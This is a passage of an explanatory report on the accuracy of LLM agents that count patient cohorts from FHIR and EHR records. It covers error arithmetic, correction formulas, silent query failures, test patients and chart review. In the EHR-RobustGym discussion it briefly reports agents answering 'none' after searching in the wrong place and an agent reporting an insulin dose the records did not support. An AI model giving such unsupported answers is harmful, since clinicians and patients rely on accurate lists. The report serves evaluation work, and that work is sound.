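- A planner that notices a surprising count across a population and corrects its own plan. CohortFlow's tests cover corrections that a user makes, and only three of them ran on patient data.
- A model trained to plan FHIR searches over many patients.
- Any of these at a hospital whose codes and profiles the developers hadn't seen.

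The 31-page plan is calculated from invented numbers. FLARE's timings suggest that a server can deliver that much data in a couple of seconds, but they don't show how often an agent would choose the right codes or find the latest result first.

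## How errors add up over many patients and how to check answers

An agent could answer a population question by judging patients one at a time and counting those who qualify. Suppose 500 of a hospital's 10,000 patients, or 5%, truly meet the diabetes manager's criteria. The agent's total depends on its sensitivity, the share of those 500 that it counts, and its specificity, the share of the other 9,500 that it correctly leaves out. If both are 77%:

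```
correctly counted = 500 × 0.77    =   385
wrongly counted   = 9,500 × 0.23  = 2,185
reported total    = 385 + 2,185   = 2,570, or 25.7%
```

The agent reports five times too many patients, and 85% of those on its list don't belong there. It judges most patients correctly, but only 1 in 20 meets the criteria, so the patients it wrongly includes far outnumber those who qualify.

The 77% is only an illustration. It is the share of mixed benchmark questions that a small model trained by Knorr and colleagues answered correctly, which is neither sensitivity nor specificity. To measure those, someone would have to ask the agent the same yes-or-no question about many patients for whom the correct answer is already known.

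Better agents still overcount:

| Sensitivity and specificity | Correctly counted | Wrongly counted | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 385 | 2,185 | 2,570 |
| 95% | 475 | 475 | 950 |
| 99% | 495 | 95 | 590 |

The number of errors grows with the number of patients, so the error rate is no lower at a bigger hospital. The total can also be right by accident. If half of all patients met the criteria, an agent with 77% for both rates would report exactly half, but 23% of the patients on its list wouldn't meet the criteria.

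### A measured example

*Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record* (Miranti, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) describes Stanford's test of an agent of this kind on real patients. The agent, which used GPT-4o mini, read the notes of 5,299 surgical patients to find infections at the site of the operation. It flagged all 146 infections that specialists had identified, along with 1,576 patients whom the specialists had ruled out, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 69.4%. Counting only the flags would give an infection rate of 32% instead of 2.8%.

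In a sample of the false alarms, the agent mistook harmless fluid for infection, misread words such as "discharge", or flagged people whose surgery was meant to treat an existing infection. A newer model might avoid many of these errors. The model tested was still useful as a first filter, since specialists would need to check 1,722 patients instead of 5,299. The reduction may be smaller in practice because the hospital already had software that picks out likely cases.

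### Correcting the total

If the hospital knows the agent's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards to the true share. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, which dates from 1978:

```
true share = (reported share + specificity − 1)
             ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

           = (0.257 + 0.77 − 1) ÷ (0.77 + 0.77 − 1)
           = 0.05
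```

The correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity. If the agent's specificity is really 75%, it reports a share of 27.6%, and a hospital that still assumes 77% gets a corrected share of 8.5% instead of 5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the formula's denominator is small, as it is for a weak agent. The formula also corrects only the total, so the manager still wouldn't know which 500 patients to contact.

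### One query for everyone

A single query applies the same rule to every patient. If the rule is wrong, the error is systematic, and a person can often find it by reading the query.

In *EHR-Complex* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents queried the records of 365,000 MIMIC-IV patients with SQL or Python. One question was about patients whose first hospital stay included a certain diagnosis and blood test. The agent used each patient's first matching stay, even if the patient had been in hospital before, and reported 771 patients instead of 250. Another agent had to count patients with a particular asthma code who later had a hormone test and a prescription for acetaminophen. It included other asthma codes and any drug name containing "acetaminophen", and reported 33 patients instead of 15.

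Both queries ran without an error, but someone comparing each query with its question could spot the difference. The second difference may not be a mistake, since a doctor might well want to include drug names that contain more than the single word. Someone reading the query can at least see that choice, but there is no single rule to read when an agent makes 10,000 separate judgements.

Population questions were much harder for the same models. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 85% of single-patient questions and 45% of population questions, averaged over six topics. Strict marking probably explains some of the gap, since one misclassified patient makes a count wrong. Query length doesn't explain it, because the reference queries for population questions had slightly fewer parts on average.

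Reading a query has limits too. A reader who sees the LOINC code for HbA1c can't tell from the query that the hospital uses a local code. An agent may also write a different query the next time it gets the same question. In a related test, *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) ran each question four times. GPT-5.4 got 82.4% of the questions right at least once but only 44.5% right every time. Saving a checked query and running it again is safer than having the agent rewrite it.

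### Silent failures

The most dangerous errors don't show up in the server's response. A search with the wrong code, for example, simply returns an empty result. Under HL7's search rules, a search for a period before the server's records begin does the same. If a hospital's data starts in 2001, a search for illnesses that began by 1995 can return nothing even though many patients had them.

The same fault can push the manager's total up or down, depending on where it occurs:

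| Fault | In the search for diabetes diagnoses | In the search for insulin orders |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong code, so nothing matches | Too low | Too high |
| Server ignores a filter | Too high | Too low |
| Program misses some pages | Too low | Too high |
| Program counts records, not patients | Too high | Usually no effect |
| Another clinic holds the record | Too low | Too high |

Two faults can partly cancel out, so a plausible total is weak evidence that the query worked.

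Duplicates can distort rankings as well as totals. For one *EHR-Complex* question, the agent had to find the five most common diagnoses among patients who had a certain blood test. It counted every pairing of a test with a diagnosis, so a patient with 30 tests counted 30 times as much as a patient with one. It ranked anaemia from acute blood loss first, though that diagnosis wasn't in the correct top five.

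A person can also appear twice because a hospital has two Patient records for them, perhaps in separate systems behind one FHIR address. If the HbA1c result belongs to one record and the insulin order to the other, a program will classify the patient as not on insulin.

Missing records are the hardest to handle, because sometimes "none" is the correct answer. The agents that Lee and colleagues tested also answered "none" after searching in the wrong place. An agent needs evidence to support an answer of "none", such as the same code finding results for other patients.

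*EHR-RobustGym* tests this by pairing each answerable question with a similar one that the records can't support. One unsupported question asks for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium rose above 6.0. The high result came at 10:00 and no insulin followed it, but an agent reported a dose given at 09:00. To pass, an agent must report that there is no answer and show why. GPT-4.1 gave no answer to 81% of the unsupported questions, but only 35% of those responses included adequate evidence. GPT-5.4 correctly handled 65.5% of the unsupported questions about single patients and 46% of those about populations.

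Training can help, but the results depend on the examples. When Qiao and colleagues trained a small model only on answerable questions, it almost never handled unsupported ones correctly. Training only on unsupported questions caused the reverse problem.

### Checking the request

Strict parameter handling catches misspelt and unsupported filters before they affect a count. In FHIR Chat's *When an invalid query parameter variable is attempted* (2020), a discussion among developers, Chris Moesel argued that ignoring unsupported filters is dangerous in healthcare, not just frustrating. If a server doesn't support strict handling, the program has to fall back on the "self" link. LinuxForHealth, which documents one FHIR server, also describes a header that requests warnings alongside the results:

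```
Prefer: return=OperationOutcome, handling=lenient
```

A program can also check each filter against the server's CapabilityStatement before sending the search. This catches parameters the server doesn't offer, but not every unsupported feature. In FHIR Chat's *Search modifiers* (2017), a developer pointed out that the statement had no place to list modifiers such as `:in`. The suggested workaround was to send a trial search and inspect the "self" link.

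None of these checks can detect a valid request for the wrong thing. A search for the wrong insulin code passes all of them.

### Test patients and second counts

Test patients with known answers catch errors of logic. A developer can add invented patients to a test copy of the server, run the query and compare the result with the expected list. For the manager's question, useful patients would include:

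| Test patient | Error that the patient reveals |
|---|---|
| HbA1c of 9.8% in February and 7.4% in September | Query applies the threshold before finding the latest result |
| Healthy HbA1c of 35 mmol/mol | Query ignores units |
| Insulin order that points to a separate Medication | Query searches only orders that contain the drug's code |
| Old insulin order and active metformin order | Query matches "insulin" and "active" on different orders |
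| Three diabetes diagnoses | Query counts diagnoses instead of patients |

Test patients are only as realistic as the developer makes them. If their records all use LOINC codes, a query can pass every test and still fail on a hospital's local codes.

With real data, a program could check the manager's total by counting once through FHIR search and once with SQL on an export from the same day. A difference might reveal missing pages or an ignored filter. The program should compare the lists of patients as well as the totals. But if both methods use the same incomplete list of insulin codes, both will produce the same wrong list of patients.

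Two definitions of a disease can also be used to check each other. In *Equivalence of Type 2 Diabetes Prevalence Estimates*, Wandai, Allen and colleagues (2025) compared the definitions that two American networks use. They used a method called two one-sided tests, in which researchers first decide how large a difference is acceptable, then test whether the real difference is smaller than that in both directions. This is stricter than looking for a significant difference and finding none, which can happen just because there is too little data.

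### Comparing the list with patients' charts

Chart review, in which clinicians read a sample of full records, is the usual standard for checking a cohort. It can catch wrong codes and definitions that the other checks miss, but it can't find treatment that is not recorded in the chart.

A good query can be very accurate. *Recorded Adoption of SGLT2 Inhibitors from 2022 to 2025 Among Adults* tested a query for a type of heart failure at a Jordanian hospital on 700 records that its developers hadn't used to write it. The query found 159 of the 173 patients who had the condition and wrongly included eight others. Its sensitivity was 92%, its specificity was 98.5%, and its positive predictive value, the share of selected patients who had the condition, was 95%. The mistakes often came from outdated wording or from abbreviations that appeared only in clinicians' notes.

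The 95% positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is. About a quarter of the sampled patients had it. If only 2% had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 55%.

Diagnosis codes can be less reliable. *Clinical Validation of Type 1 Diabetes Coding in Hospital Discharge Records* (Gómez-Coronado-Martín, Salinero-Fort and colleagues, 2026) found that only 75.3% of 384 admissions with a type 1 diabetes code at a Madrid hospital met the clinical criteria. Most of the rest were for people with type 2 diabetes who took insulin. A search for type 2 codes could miss such patients, though the manager's count would leave out most of them anyway because of the insulin.

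The review found no missed cases among 384 admissions without the code, but this is weak evidence because the disease is rare. The reported specificity of 80% applies only to the review's sample. The team chose equal numbers of admissions with and without the code, whereas only 0.54% of the hospital's discharges had it. If a quarter of those codes are wrong, specificity across all discharges is above 99.8%, so using 80% in the correction formula for the whole hospital would give a badly wrong answer.

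Samples are often small. *Strategies for Creating Robust Patient Groups to Study Diverse Conditions* describes a study that reviewed about 200 charts from a group of about 50,000 patients. If 180 of 200 charts confirm the diagnosis, the true share of patients in the group who have it is probably between 85% and 93%, which is precise enough for many purposes.

Reviewing only the selected patients can't show whom the query missed. In *When algorithms infer gender*, 11 of the 20 validation studies measured only positive predictive value, a common choice because chart review takes a lot of time. Adding a random sample of the patients left out may not help much. If 100 of 9,600 excluded patients should have been selected, a sample of 200 will contain only about two of them. It makes more sense to search groups where misses are likely, such as patients who take a diabetes drug but have no diabetes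 diagnosis.

Developing a reliable definition can take far more work than checking one. *Standardizing phenotypic algorithms for the classification of degenerative rotator cuff tear* describes reviewing over 4,500 charts, in repeated rounds, before formal validation began. Few hospitals would do that for a one-off question, but it could be worthwhile for a definition that many people will use.

### Who a wrong list affects

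The documented cases show wrong lists and wasted work more clearly than injuries to patients. At Stanford, false alarms gave infection specialists extra charts to review, but the specialists removed the false alarms before anyone counted them as infections. In Nottingham, the agent confused an enzyme treatment with a cancer drug and gave a pharmacist a useless count. Boyle and colleagues report no harm to patients from that error.

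The same system can list patients aged 75 or over who take at least 15 medicines and haven't had a medication review. A patient wrongly left off that list could wait longer for a review, with no obvious sign to staff. User complaints are a poor safeguard against such omissions because staff gave feedback on only 47 of 354 chats, and a person checking a list can more easily spot a patient who doesn't belong than one who is missing.

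Errors affect some groups of patients more than others. In the Madrid sample, the type 1 diabetes code was right for everyone under 30, while specificity fell to 60% among people aged 80 or over. A single accuracy figure for the whole hospital would hide that difference, so reviewers should check results by age and other relevant groups.

### What to report with an answer

Even a correct count of patients with a condition means little without the definition of that condition. *PhenoFit* cites reviews that found 66 algorithms for identifying asthma and 30 for heart failure, and notes that algorithms for the same condition don't always select equivalent groups of patients.

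For the invented hospital with 6,500 adults who have type 2 diabetes, an answer to the manager could look like this:

```
Answer:       520 adults
Out of:       6,500 adults with a type 2 diabetes diagnosis
Untested:     1,200 with no HbA1c in the past 12 months
Definition:   latest HbA1c over 9%, no active insulin order
Codes:        [full lists, with version numbers]
Data:         live FHIR server, 5 December 2026
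Coverage:     this hospital's records only
Query:        [the searches and the program that joins them]
Checks:       [tests run, charts reviewed, errors found]
```

The percentage depends on the denominator. The 520 patients are 8% of all adults with type 2 diabetes but almost 10% of those with a recent test. If the manager instead wanted everyone with poor control, whether or not they take insulin, and counted untested patients as poorly controlled, as the American quality measure does, the total would be 2,100, or 32% of all adults with type 2 diabetes.
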